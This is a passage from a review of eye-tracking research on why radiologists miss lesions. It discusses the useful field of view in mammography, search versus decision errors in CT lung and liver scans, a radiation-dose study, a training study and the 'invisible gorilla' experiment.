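The three fields overlap, and Wu and Wolfe do not claim that each has its own mechanism in the brain. Their 2019 review illustrates the difference between resolution and attention with a clock face on which one number is out of sequence. A viewer looking at a cross in the middle can read any of the numbers without moving her eyes, so all of them are inside her resolution field. But she has to attend to the numbers to check them, and a single fixation of a quarter to a third of a second may be too short to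 find the one that is out of sequence. If she doesn't check that number in time, she misses it despite being able to read it.

According to Wolfe and colleagues, most earlier measurements in radiology were of the resolution field. These measurements show where a reader could identify a lesion, but not whether she attended to that part of the image during a particular fixation.

Wolfe and his colleagues estimated the exploratory field from the saccades that readers made before their eyes first reached the mass. These averaged 3.9 degrees, whereas random jumps over the same area would have averaged about 8. Three-quarters of the readers' saccades fell within an upright ellipse about 12 degrees tall and 8 to 10 degrees wide, which roughly followed the shape of the breast in the image.

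The attentional field is harder to measure. One approach assumes that when the eyes jump to a target, the viewer noticed it from where she was looking before, so the length of the jump indicates how far away she could notice it. In the first 2022 experiment, people searched for a letter T among Ls. Jumps to the T averaged 3.7 degrees and other search jumps 4.4 degrees, as one would expect if people search widely and then notice a target once it is fairly close.

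In the mammograms, by contrast, first jumps to the mass were slightly longer, at 4.2 degrees, than the search jumps. Wolfe and colleagues explain that a reader may look at part of the breast because it seems worth checking, and recognise the mass only after her eyes land on it. Eye movements can't distinguish this from a jump to a mass she has already noticed. Wolfe and colleagues therefore chose what they consider a conservative estimate, that a target within 3 degrees of fixation is inside the attentional field.

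### The eyes often pass by a mass two degrees away

Wolfe and his colleagues looked at all the fixations before a reader's eyes first reached a mass. When a fixation was about 2 degrees from the mass, the next saccade went to the mass only about 30 per cent of the time. If readers examined everything within 3 degrees of their gaze, the next saccade should nearly always have gone there.

Even on trials in which the reader found the mass, most saccades from nearby went elsewhere, though the chance of moving to the mass was somewhat lower on trials in which the reader never found it. The eyes might already have been committed to another destination when the reader noticed the mass, or might have aimed at it and landed short. To allow for this, the researchers checked whether any of the next three saccades reached the mass. On successful trials, this happened only about 60 per cent of the time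 from 2 to 3 degrees away, so delay alone does not explain why so few saccades went straight to the mass.

Another explanation is that the useful field was much smaller than 3 degrees. Wolfe and his colleagues take their definition of the field from Hulleman and Olivers, who argue that it shrinks as a task gets harder, until the viewer can process only the item she is looking at. A reader with such a narrow field wouldn't notice a mass 2 degrees away, and her eyes would reach it only by chance.

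Wolfe and his colleagues tested this by estimating how often the eyes would land on a mass by chance. For each fixation, they picked the location of one of the set's 60 masses at random and checked whether the next saccade landed there. This accounted for masses being more common in some parts of the breast. The eyes reached these random locations far less often than they reached the real mass, so readers were evidently getting some information from the area around their gaze. The test doesn't show that they had recognised the mass, because a bright lump may draw the eyes more than an average location does before the reader knows what it is.

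The researchers conclude that a viewer processes only part of the area around a fixation. They compare this to an apple picker who stops at a tree, takes some of the fruit and moves on. This partial processing may also help to explain how radiologists in another experiment could look at or near a picture of a gorilla in a CT scan without reporting it.

A reader's eyes might not move to a mass 2 degrees away because she has already examined it from there and wrongly judged it to be normal tissue. This explanation is hard to rule out for mammograms, since a mass can look like normal tissue. It is much less plausible for the letter searches, because a T that someone has properly examined is hard to mistake for an L. Yet in those searches too, Wu and Wolfe found that the chance of moving to a nearby target on the next saccade was always well below 100 per cent. The letter experiments therefore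 strengthen the case for incomplete sampling, although they don't show how many of the missed masses it explains.

When Wolfe and colleagues grouped fixations near a mass by duration, longer fixations were no more likely to lead to a saccade to the mass and, if anything, were less likely. Readers may pause longer when they are studying something at the point of gaze, which leaves less attention for its surroundings. If so, a long dwell on one spot is not evidence that the reader checked the area beside it.

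The size of the sampled area probably also changes as people work. *Hold it there!* (2026), an eye-tracking paper on search tasks, found that fixation length varied within a single search and that eye movements changed as people repeated the task. It attributes these changes to a field that adjusts in size, so that practised viewers can consider more items in each fixation. If so, a fixed radius, whether 1.5 or 3.5 degrees, would fit some moments of a search better than others.

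Readers get some information from the whole image at once. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists saw a mammogram for between 250 ms and two seconds and then judged whether it was abnormal. They did better than chance even when they had no time to move their eyes. But when they had to mark the most suspicious place on an outline of the breast, their marks were no better than guesses, however confident they had been. They also did better than chance at judging whether a woman had cancer from an image of her other breast, which had no visible lesion. A reader can therefore correctly sense that something is wrong with a breast without noticing the mass.

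### How much of the breast readers covered

Wolfe and colleagues calculated the probability that a reader had seen each place in the image. They took the observed chance that the next saccade would go to a mass at a given distance from the point of gaze, and subtracted the chance of landing there by accident. The result was about 0.25 at the point of gaze and fell to 0.05 at about 10 degrees. If a single fixation only samples its surroundings, drawing circles around the fixations and adding up their area can't measure how much of an image a reader has examined.

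Several fixations can give the reader a chance to see the same place. She fails to see it only if she fails on every one of them, so the probability that she has seen it is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability for the first fixation, p₂ for the second, and so on. In the example Wolfe and his colleagues give, one fixation has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.2. The chance of failing both times is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves a probability of 0.44 that the reader saw the place. The total rises quickly with more fixations. Five fixations with a probability of 0.25 each give 0.76, and ten give 0.94.

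The formula treats each fixation as an independent chance to see the mass, which the researchers admit is probably too simple. If a reader misses a mass because it blends into the surrounding tissue, she may miss it on the next fixation for the same reason, and the formula will overstate how likely she was to see it. In some of the experiment's search errors, for example, the calculated probability of seeing the mass was close to 1, but the reader never looked within 1.5 degrees of it and missed it. Wolfe and his colleagues suggest that she was attending to other places near where she was looking.

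The figure of 0.25 is also questionable, since it implies that a reader has only a one-in-four chance of seeing something she is looking straight at. It comes from counting where the eyes went next, which is only an indirect sign of what the reader saw. To test how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the calculation with two other fields. One had a radius of 5 degrees, with a probability of 0.7 everywhere inside it. The other had a radius of 2 degrees, and the reader was assumed to see everything inside it. The smaller field gave much lower coverage, but the differences between kinds of trial stayed the same.

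Readers covered the least of the image when they found the mass, because they clicked on it and stopped. When they missed it without a false alarm, they covered about as much as when they correctly judged a breast to be normal. Coverage in these misses was about the same for search, recognition and decision errors. Among search errors, coverage was noticeably lower only when the reader had clicked on healthy tissue, which ended the trial.

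This counts against the view that radiologists miss cancers because they stop looking too soon. If hasty searches caused the misses, readers should have looked at less of the image when they missed a mass than when they correctly judged a breast normal. Low coverage alone would not prove that a search was too hasty. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites Krupinski's finding that radiologists inspected only about half of a mammogram before deciding that it had no lesion. But Wu and Wolfe point out that readers often look at less of an image as they gain expertise, because they learn which parts they can safely skip.

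Equal coverage does not prove that readers searched for long enough, though. A reader who always stops after examining 80 per cent of the breast will have the same coverage on normal images as on those where she misses a mass, but she will still miss some masses in the remaining 20 per cent. A longer search might find those. But search errors made up only a quarter of the plain misses, so looking at more of the breast could have prevented at most about a quarter of them.

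A more serious weakness is that three-quarters of the mammograms in the experiment had a mass, and the readers knew that masses would be much more common than in screening, where about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of women have cancer. People tend to stop searching sooner when most images are normal, and radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Early stopping could therefore be a bigger problem in a clinic than it was at the conference. Wolfe and colleagues accept this possibility, but note that forcing non-experts to search for longer when targets were rare had not improved their performance.

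The task also differed from clinical reading in that readers had only one view of one breast and no earlier mammograms for comparison. They knew they were looking for a single mass, and the first click ended the trial, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have continued after marking something. These differences make the overall miss rate of 40 per cent a poor guide to screening. They matter less for the finding that the eyes pass by nearby masses, since that also held on trials where the reader went on to find the mass.

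### Lesions the reader could not have seen

The three labels are also misleading when a lesion was too faint for anyone to see, even though an eye tracker can still sort such a miss by where the reader looked. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images, so more than half are not.

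In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, Kavuri, Gifford and Das (2026) first set aside the misses in which the lesion was not visible, then sorted the rest. They simulated digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices through the breast. Some slices had a lesion, either a 3 mm sphere or a 6 mm mass with spikes radiating from it. Six physicists and engineers, none of them radiologists, searched single slices and marked where they thought the lesion was.

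In a separate session, one of the six viewed each lesion with a box drawn around it and rated how visible the lesion was. The same person also rated boxes placed at random in images without a lesion. Kavuri and colleagues classed a lesion as not visible if its rating was no higher than the 90th percentile of the ratings for these empty boxes. Nartker and colleagues likewise recommend including trials without a target, which help distinguish people who could not perceive something from people who were reluctant to report it.

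Kavuri and his colleagues then sorted the misses of visible lesions into three types. They counted a miss as a search error if the observer never fixated the lesion, a recognition error if the observer fixated it once for less than a second, and a decision error if the observer fixated it more than once or for at least a second in total. They give the results as shares of all images with a lesion, and the other two columns of this table are calculated from those shares.

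| Outcome | Share of images with a lesion | Share of all misses | Share of misses of visible lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 56% | – | – |
| Not visible | 25% | 57% | – |
| Search error | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| Recognition error | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| Decision error | 11% | 25% | 58% |

More than half of the misses are therefore excluded before the rest are classified. The usual rule would have included them and given each one of the three labels. Search errors would then have made up 66 per cent of all misses if the observers had never looked at any of these lesions, and decision errors would have made up 82 per cent if they had looked at every one repeatedly. Researchers who don't check whether observers can see the lesions could thus reach opposite conclusions about the main cause of misses, depending on where the observers happened to look.

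The first of these distortions seems more likely, since a lesion that nobody can see is unlikely to attract the eyes. Results from the simulated images give this some support. Kavuri and colleagues found that observers spent less time on lesions in denser breasts, which they attribute to more of those lesions going unfixated. Without a check on visibility, some of these failures would look like poor searching when the lesion was actually hard to see.

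Search, recognition and decision errors made up 21, 21 and 58 per cent of the misses of visible lesions, close to the 25, 25 and 50 per cent in the mammogram studies. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the rule for decision errors was broader here. Two fixations of 150 ms each would count as a decision error under this rule, but as a recognition error under the 480 ms rule that Wolfe and his colleagues used. Some of the 58 per cent may be such brief looks.

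The researchers also calculated how much contrast a lesion needed for observers to succeed 80 per cent of the time at each stage. On their scale, it needed a contrast of 0.072 for observers to look at it, 0.078 to get past the recognition stage and 0.096 for them to mark it correctly. The order of these numbers follows from the method, since each stage also counts the failures of earlier stages. But a lesion needed about a third more contrast to be reported than to be looked at, so observers looked at many lesions that were not clear enough to convince them. These misses count as decision errors under the rule, but better images might prevent more of them than better judgement would.

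The visibility check has its own weaknesses. It depends on one person's ratings, and some of the other five may have been able to see lesions that this person could not. The box may also have made lesions easier to see than they were during the search, as the circles did in Krupinski's 1993 chest experiments. Some lesions that passed the check might then have been practically invisible without a box, and missing them would be counted as the observer's error. On the other hand, the 90th percentile is a strict standard and may have excluded some lesions that were faint but possible to find.

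Wolfe and colleagues did not rate the visibility of their 60 masses in this way. Clinicians had previously diagnosed all of them, but the readers saw the mammograms on a laptop, with about a fourteenth of the original pixels. The researchers argue that this reduction would mainly have hidden very small features such as calcifications, which these images did not contain. But accuracy varied greatly between images, and some of the masses that readers missed most often may have been close to invisible on that screen. Visibility ratings of the same reduced images, with boxes around the masses and matching healthy areas, would show how many of the roughly 400 misses to exclude because the mass was not visible.

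## CT scans: gaze in a stack of images

A CT scan shows the inside of the body as a stack of thin cross-sections, called slices, which the radiologist scrolls through on a screen. A chest scan has about 300 slices, according to *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (Rubin, 2015). A lung nodule 4 to 10 mm across fills at most 0.013 per cent of the lung volume, and the radiologist has two to five minutes to find it.

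A nodule on a chest film stays in view as long as the film does, but on a CT scan it appears only on the slices that pass through it. If the slices are 1.25 mm thick, a 5 mm nodule is on about four of them. A reader who spends 3 minutes and 16 seconds on 300 slices has each slice on the screen for an average of 0.65 seconds, so the nodule is visible for about 2.6 seconds in total. Readers can stop at a slice that interests them, so the real times vary. Still, the average missed nodule on chest films received three seconds of gaze, which is longer than a typical nodule in such a scan is visible.

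To tell whether a reader looked near a lesion, researchers have to combine her gaze position with the number of the slice on the screen at that moment. The circle around the lesion becomes a volume, and they have to decide how wide it should be within a slice and how many slices above and below the lesion it should include. Scrolling also makes it harder to divide eye movements into fixations and saccades. Structures seem to slide sideways as the reader scrolls, and Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, note that the eyes probably follow them smoothly, a movement that is neither a fixation nor a saccade.

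Williams and Drew also point out that a search error can happen in two ways in a stack of images. The reader may never open the slices that contain the lesion, or she may display them while looking elsewhere. The usual rule gives both errors the same label, although a reader who skips slices needs different advice from one who scrolls through all of them but looks at only part of the image.

### Thirteen radiologists and 157 artificial nodules

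For *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (2015), Rubin, Roos and colleagues inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across, at random places in the lungs on 40 CT scans, so they knew where every nodule was. With real nodules, researchers usually rely on a panel of experts to set the standard. In one study Rubin cites, radiologists' measured detection rate ranged from 51 to 83 per cent depending on which experts had set it.

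Thirteen radiologists searched the scans for nodules while an eye tracker followed their gaze through the stack. The team counted any part of the lung within 50 pixels (about 3 cm) of a gaze point as covered. By this measure, the radiologists covered an average of 26.7 per cent of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds per scan. Of their 992 correct detections, 990 were of nodules inside the covered volume.

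Radiologists therefore almost never reported a nodule without looking near it. They may still have first noticed some nodules from further away, because a radiologist who notices a spot 5 cm from where she is looking will normally look at it before she marks it, which brings it inside the covered volume. The 990 detections show where the radiologists had looked by the end of the reading, but not how far away each nodule was when they first noticed it.

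Rubin gives the circle's full width as 2.6 degrees of visual angle, so the 50-pixel distance is 1.3 degrees, close to the 1.5 degrees that Wolfe and colleagues used for mammograms. Van De Luecht and Reed conclude that the useful field of view shrinks from 5 degrees on chest films to 2.7 degrees on CT, but they describe the 5 degrees as a radius, while the CT figure seems to be a diameter. If so, the radius shrinks from 5 degrees to about 1.35 degrees.

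The radiologists differed both in how many nodules they covered and in how many of these they reported. Coverage ranged from 86 to 143 of the 157 nodules. The share of covered nodules that a reader reported ranged from 47 of 100 to 103 of 124. The misses and averages in the table are calculated from the published figures, and the table leaves out the two detections outside the covered volume.

| Reader | Nodules covered | Reported | Missed without being covered | Missed although covered |
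|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reporting rate | 100 | 47 | 57 | 53 |
| Highest reporting rate | 124 | 103 | 33 | 21 |
| Average of all 13 (approximate) | 118 | 76 | 39 | 42 |

The reader in the first row found the fewest nodules. She covered only 100 of the 157 and reported only 47 per cent of those, and these two problems were about equal in size. She would have found 74 nodules if she had covered all 157 and still reported 47 per cent, or 83 if she had covered the same 100 but matched the best reader's reporting rate of 83 per cent. Either change would have brought her close to the average, but still well below the highest total of 114. The estimate of 74 is probably too high, because it assumes that the nodules she never looked near were as easy to recognise as the others.

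Across the 13 readers, about half of the misses were search errors, compared with 30 per cent in the 1978 film study and a quarter of the misses without a false alarm on mammograms. Rubin and his colleagues grouped the other half, recognition and decision errors, together as failures of "recognition-acceptance" instead of dividing them by dwell time. Readers who covered more of the lung tended to find more nodules, with a correlation of 0.62. With only 13 readers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.87, so coverage may explain most of the differences between readers or hardly any of them.

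The search was less haphazard than the figure of 26.7 per cent suggests. If the readers' eyes had moved without regard to the nodules, they would have covered about 27 per cent of them, or 42 of 157, but they covered about 118. This is partly because readers look at whatever they mark, but they also covered about half of the nodules they missed. Something about the missed nodules may have drawn the readers' eyes without leading to a report. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues report in *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules by Radiologists* that radiologists' eye movements and pupils change when they look at a nodule they fail to recognise. Readers may also have spent their time in parts of the lung that happened to contain more nodules.

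Rubin writes in his review that readers found only two of the 1,050 nodules that their gaze never approached. The figure of 1,050 is probably too high. Thirteen readers had 2,041 chances to find a nodule and succeeded in 992, so 1,050 is about the number of all misses, including those near the gaze. Rubin also writes that, on average, 25 per cent of nodules lay outside the volume that a reader's gaze covered, which would be about 510. Readers would then have found about 0.4 per cent of these nodules instead of 0.2 per cent, still within the "less than 1%" that Diagnostic Imaging quotes from the original paper.

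The average detection rate of 49 per cent is for very small nodules, most of which are harmless at this size, so it does not mean that radiologists miss half of all lung cancers on CT. In two large screening trials that Rubin reviews, radiologists detected 94 to 96 per cent of the lesions that proved to be cancer. One of these figures falls to 85 per cent when the count includes cancers found between screenings.

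### Scanning each slice or drilling through the stack

How a radiologist scrolls through a scan affects which nodules she looks at. In *Scanners and drillers*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists searching chest scans tended to follow one of two strategies. Scanners look over a whole slice before moving slowly on to the next. Drillers keep their eyes on one region of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then do the same for another region.

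The main difficulty of the task is that a blood vessel cut across its width can look almost identical to a nodule on a single slice. Drilling might help because, as the reader scrolls, the vessel continues from slice to slice while the nodule appears and vanishes. *Computational assessment of visual search strategies in volumetric medical images* (Wen and colleagues, 2016) compared readers' gaze with computer maps of what should attract the eye. Drillers' gaze fitted better with a map that included changes between slices, and scanners' gaze with a map of the single slice.

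Rubin reports that the drillers in Drew's experiment found 60 per cent of the nodules and the scanners 48 per cent. Drew and colleagues put the share of search errors at 45 per cent for scanners and 32 per cent for drillers. Van De Luecht and Reed put it at 60 per cent for scanners and 30 per cent for drillers. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but scanners made more search errors in both accounts.

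If Drew's percentages are shares of each group's misses, scanners would have missed about 23 per cent of all nodules because they never looked at them, and drillers about 13 per cent. Scanners would have looked at another 29 per cent and still missed them, and drillers 27 per cent. On this reading, drillers found more nodules mostly because they looked at more of them, and they were hardly any better at recognising what they looked at.

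However, the radiologists chose their own strategy, and the drillers had more practice. Van De Luecht and Reed report that the drillers read about 45 chest scans a week, compared with 20 for the scanners. Williams and Drew accept that the group was too small to separate the effect of strategy from that of experience. The drillers' advantage also doesn't extend to every kind of image. Williams and Drew cite a study of abdominal and pelvic CT in which drillers were no more accurate than scanners, and one of breast tomosynthesis in which every reader drilled.

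The number of passes through the stack may matter more than the label for a reader's search style. Rubin shows the gaze paths of two readers on the same scan. The first went down through the front of the lungs and back up through the rear. The second made nine passes, four through the right lung, three through the left and two more through the right. Over all 40 scans, the first reader found 46 per cent of the nodules and the second found 73 per cent. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (Ba, Shams and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with 20 radiologists, who looked for simulated tumours in 15 liver scans. The number of passes a radiologist made predicted her coverage of the liver and her search errors better than an index of her eye movements did. Radiologists who made more passes found more tumours, but they also took more time, which could explain part of the gain.

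The mix of errors also changes from one task to another. Williams and Drew report that decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses in Drew's lung scans, whereas they were the most common kind in the 1978 chest film study. In a virtual flight through a colon reconstructed from CT slices, readers made almost no search errors, and most misses were recognition errors. In breast tomosynthesis, readers missed microcalcifications about equally often through search and recognition errors, but they missed masses mostly through recognition errors.

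Williams and Drew suggest that lesions are easier to identify in a stack because other structures no longer overlap them as they do on a film. This would explain why readers made fewer decision errors, but not the difference between microcalcifications and masses, since readers searched for both in the same kind of image. Size more likely explains that difference. A reader can notice a large mass beside the point of gaze but has to look almost directly at a speck of calcium to see it, and a stack leaves her less time for each place. In one comparison, readers found more microcalcifications on a single slice than in the full stack, and did equally well with masses on both.

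### How long readers looked at the liver tumours they missed

Readers in the lung experiment only had to find nodules, because every nodule counted. Radiologists reading liver scans also have to judge what they find, because a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere) can look like a harmless cyst. They may therefore see a metastasis clearly and dismiss it.

Hsieh, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Reader Variability*, asked 25 radiologists to read 40 abdominal CT scans. Eight scans were normal and the other 32 contained 91 metastases in total. The radiologists circled each suspected metastasis, and the workstation recorded their gaze and how they moved through the images. With 25 radiologists each looking for 91 metastases, there were 2,275 chances to find one, and 377 of these (about 17 per cent) were misses. The team reported how many of the missed metastases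 had received at least half a second of gaze and how many at least two seconds. In the table, a miss counts as a search error if the metastasis received less gaze than the threshold.

| Gaze on the missed metastasis | Misses | Half-second threshold | Two-second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 seconds | 111 (29%) | search error | search error |
| 0.5 to 2 seconds | 117 (31%) | decision error | search error |
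| 2 seconds or more | 149 (40%) | decision error | decision error |

Search errors make up 29 per cent of errors with a half-second threshold and 60 per cent with a two-second threshold. Health Imaging, a trade publication, took the half-second figures to mean that visual search was not the main source of errors. Someone using the two-second threshold could have concluded the opposite from the same recordings.

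The team's later papers use the two-second threshold and divide misses into only two classes, so their "search errors" include metastases that a reader looked at for a second and a half. Such a miss would be a decision error under the rule that Wolfe and colleagues applied to mammograms. The liver percentages therefore can't be compared with those from films and mammograms.

### Whether a lower radiation dose affects the two classes differently

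In *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection*, Mondal, Carter and colleagues (2026) used the two classes to study the effect of radiation dose. A lower dose is safer for the patient but makes the image noisier, and radiologists then miss more metastases. Mondal and colleagues expected noise to make metastases harder to find, but to matter less once a radiologist was looking at one.

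They first combined the 25 readers with 31 from a later study of the same scans, giving 56 sets of readings, although some radiologists took part in both studies. For each miss, they added up the time the reader spent looking within 40 pixels and two slices of the metastasis. If the pixels were about as large as in the lung experiment, this region was a flat disc around 5 cm wide and 1 cm deep. The tracker's error was typically about 15 mm at the scale of the anatomy, more than half the disc's radius. The livers with metastases had nearly three on average, so a long look at one may sometimes have counted towards a neighbour that the reader hadn't noticed.

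Mondal and her colleagues then classified the metastases. A metastasis was "search-error-dominant" if more than half of its misses had less than two seconds of gaze, and "decision-error-dominant" otherwise. They set aside 16 metastases that no reader had missed, which left 37 in the search group and 38 in the decision group. The labels don't show how much evidence supports them. A label based on one reader's miss is less reliable than one based on misses by 30 readers.

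Lowering the threshold from two seconds to one moved seven metastases, nearly a fifth of the search group, to the decision group. The search group fell from 37 to 30, and the decision group rose from 38 to 45.

The dose results came from a third study, without eye tracking, in which ten abdominal specialists read the same scans at the routine dose and at a simulated dose 40 per cent lower. Mondal and her colleagues compared the odds of detection at the two doses, meaning the number of metastases found divided by the number missed. In the search group, the specialists found 288 and missed 82 at the routine dose, giving odds of 3.5. At the lower dose, they found 253 and missed 117, giving odds of 2.2. The odds ratio, calculated from the unrounded odds, is 1.62, where 1 would mean that dose made no difference.

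| | Search group | Decision group | Ratio of the two odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at routine dose | 82 of 370 (22%) | 29 of 380 (8%) | – |
| Missed at lower dose | 117 of 370 (32%) | 38 of 380 (10%) | – |
| Odds ratio, two-second threshold (95% interval) | 1.62 (1.19 to 2.21) | 1.34 (0.80 to 2.24) | 0.82 (0.45 to 1.50) |
| Odds ratio, one-second threshold (95% interval) | 1.60 (1.17 to 2.19) | 1.44 (0.94 to 2.21) | 0.90 (0.53 to 1.53) |

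The interval excludes 1 for the search group but not for the decision group. From this, Mondal and her colleagues conclude that a lower dose significantly affects the detection of search-error-dominant metastases, while radiologists miss decision-error-dominant ones at similar rates at both doses. But a significant result in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups. The decision group had only 67 misses across both doses, compared with 199 in the search group, so its odds ratio was bound to be less precise.

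The interaction term in their statistical model, shown as the ratio in the last column, directly tests whether dose affected the two groups differently. The ratio would be 1 if the effect were the same in both. The estimate is 0.82, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.50, so the odds ratio in the decision group could be anywhere from less than half of that in the search group to 50 per cent larger. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. With the one-second threshold, the estimate is even closer to 1.

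The true uncertainty may be even greater, because the model allowed for repeated readings of the same metastasis but not for repeated readings by the same radiologist. Mondal and her colleagues acknowledge that the effect in the decision group might become significant in a larger sample. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that misses in this group happen "essentially at random" whatever the dose. The raw counts don't support this, since misses at the lower dose rose by 31 per cent in the decision group, compared with 43 per cent in the search group.

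Even a firm difference between the groups could be due to contrast rather than the type of error. At the routine dose, the specialists missed metastases in the search group almost three times as often as those in the decision group, and Mondal and her colleagues describe the search group as typically low in contrast. Added noise should obscure faint tumours most, whether readers struggle to find them or to recognise them. Comparing metastases of equal contrast from the two groups would separate these explanations. Until someone does this, following the paper's advice to fill future dose studies with search-error-dominant metastases may just mean choosing faint ones.

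### Training that reduced search errors

If search errors and decision errors have different causes, training aimed at one should not affect the other. In *A training program to reduce reader search errors for liver metastasis detection*, Hsieh, Inoue and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce both in the 31 radiologists of the later study. Fifteen were trainees, eight were abdominal specialists and eight specialised in other areas. All of them read the 40 scans before and after the training while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

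The search training used 30 other scans. According to Health Imaging's *Targeted training reduces certain radiologist errors when reading contrast-enhanced CT*, the feedback showed the radiologists where they had looked and where the lesions were. The team also coached them to take more time, use display settings suited to the liver and look at coronal images, which show the body from the front. In the earlier study, readers who spent longer on the scans and used more coronal images found more metastases. For the classification training, the radiologists rated up to 100 small image patches, most showing a benign or malignant lesion, and then saw the correct answers.

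| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors (less than two seconds of gaze) | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Decision errors (more than two seconds of gaze) | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The percentages are shares of 2,775 possible detections, so search errors fell from about 300 to about 225, while decision errors stayed at about 158. The journal version of the study, *Targeted training reduces search errors but not classification errors* (2024), gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points for the fall in search errors. Overall accuracy did not improve on a measure that also took the readers' confidence into account. The radiologists found slightly more metastases, but more false alarms or less well-judged confidence apparently offset the gain. The abdominal specialists showed no evidence of change.

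The study had no untrained comparison group, and the radiologists read the same scans twice, two to five weeks apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory. The feedback was only one part of the training, so its separate effect is unknown. Experiments by Drew and Williams and by Peltier and Becker, which showed people where they had not looked, give little reason to credit the feedback more than the coaching.

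The detection rate rose by 2.8 points, almost exactly the amount by which search errors fell, while decision errors stayed level. On balance, the radiologists turned search errors into detections. If they had only looked longer at metastases they still failed to report, those misses would have crossed the two-second threshold and become decision errors, which would have risen by as much as search errors fell. Some search errors may have become decision errors while other misses moved out of that class.

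The metastases on which they improved most also fit this account. Search errors fell by 58 per cent for metastases that readers usually found, 35 per cent for those of medium difficulty and 16 per cent for those that most readers missed. Nearly everybody recognises an easy metastasis after looking at it, so a reader who misses one with little or no gaze on it probably just needed to look. More searching helps much less with a tumour that is hard to recognise even when readers look directly at it.

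The unchanged rate of decision errors is weaker evidence. Hsieh and his colleagues concede that the classification training may have been too short to have a measurable effect, in which case the result reflects a difference between the two training methods more than between the two kinds of error. The study could also have been too imprecise to detect a modest improvement. Search errors fell by a quarter, and the same proportional fall in decision errors would have been 1.4 points. The interval for search errors extended 2.4 points on either side of the estimate. An interval for decision errors that was centered on zero and two-thirds as wide would still have included a fall of 1.4 points.

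### Whether search and decision errors are different things

Finding a lesion and judging it seem to be separate skills. In the first liver study, abdominal specialists scored 0.77 on the accuracy measure, compared with 0.71 for trainees and 0.69 for specialists in other areas, but all three groups found about the same share of the metastases. The abdominal specialists were evidently better at telling metastases from other things, or at knowing when to be confident.

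Clinical records show both kinds of failure without eye tracking. Rubin describes a review of 104 patients whose lung cancer appeared on a repeat screening scan. Researchers re-examined each patient's previous scan and checked what the radiologist had identified on it. In 24 patients, the cancer was not visible on the earlier scan. In 56, it was visible but the radiologist had not identified it, and in 24 the radiologist had identified the lesion but not classified it as cancer. The last group contains errors of judgement that can be recognised without a dwell-time threshold. The 56 unidentified cancers are harder to interpret. Twenty-one were about the size of the surrounding blood vessels, so a radiologist could have looked at one and mistaken it for a vessel without recording it.

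It remains doubtful whether the length of a look can separate recognition errors from decision errors. Williams and Drew describe an experiment in which Cain and colleagues recorded thousands of searches for more than one target and used the data to set the threshold between the two. This threshold was about a quarter of the usual value in radiology. Cain and colleagues also found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. Their results fitted better with a model in which viewers gather evidence about an object for as long as they look at it, and respond when they have enough. In that model, a reader who looks away after half a second and one who looks away after two seconds have both been gathering evidence, for different lengths of time.

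The liver studies can't settle this, because they group brief looks with no look at all. If training mainly helped with metastases that readers hadn't looked at, that would support a distinction between looking and not looking, but it wouldn't show whether there is a boundary at two seconds. Reporting the change separately for no gaze, half a second, one second and two seconds would show where the benefit stops.

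It would help even more if readers marked every lesion they saw and labelled it benign or malignant. The readers in this study marked only suspected metastases, so a tumour that someone mistook for a cyst went unmarked, just like one that nobody noticed. Mondal and her colleagues note that a radiologist might dismiss a metastasis as a cyst in less than two seconds, and their data include a few short looks that may have been such dismissals. With the labels, researchers could identify many wrong dismissals directly, however briefly the reader had looked.

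## Unexpected and second findings that were looked at and not reported

In the studies of chest films, mammograms and CT scans described so far, readers knew what kind of lesion to look for. In a clinic, a radiologist searching a scan for lung cancer should also report any breast tumour. Wu and Wolfe call such a lesion an incidental finding, one that may matter to the patient but is not the main target of the search. They stress that radiologists train to detect these findings rather than finding them only by chance.

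Even so, radiologists find a lesion much less often when they are not specifically looking for it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes Garg and colleagues' study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients. These counts don't show whether the first group had looked at the lesions they missed.

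### A gorilla in a lung scan

For *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. According to National Geographic, this scan had 239 slices and the gorilla appeared on five in a row, fading in from half transparent to fully visible and then out again. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83 per cent) did not report it.

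Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while focusing on something else. The gorilla is a reference to an earlier experiment in which people counted the passes in a video of a ball game. About half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

Of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla in the scan, 12 had looked directly at it. Some later papers wrongly state that all 20 had. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who looked runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. The 12 looked at the gorilla for an average of 547 ms, although Drew told National Geographic that the majority had looked at it "for extended periods of time".

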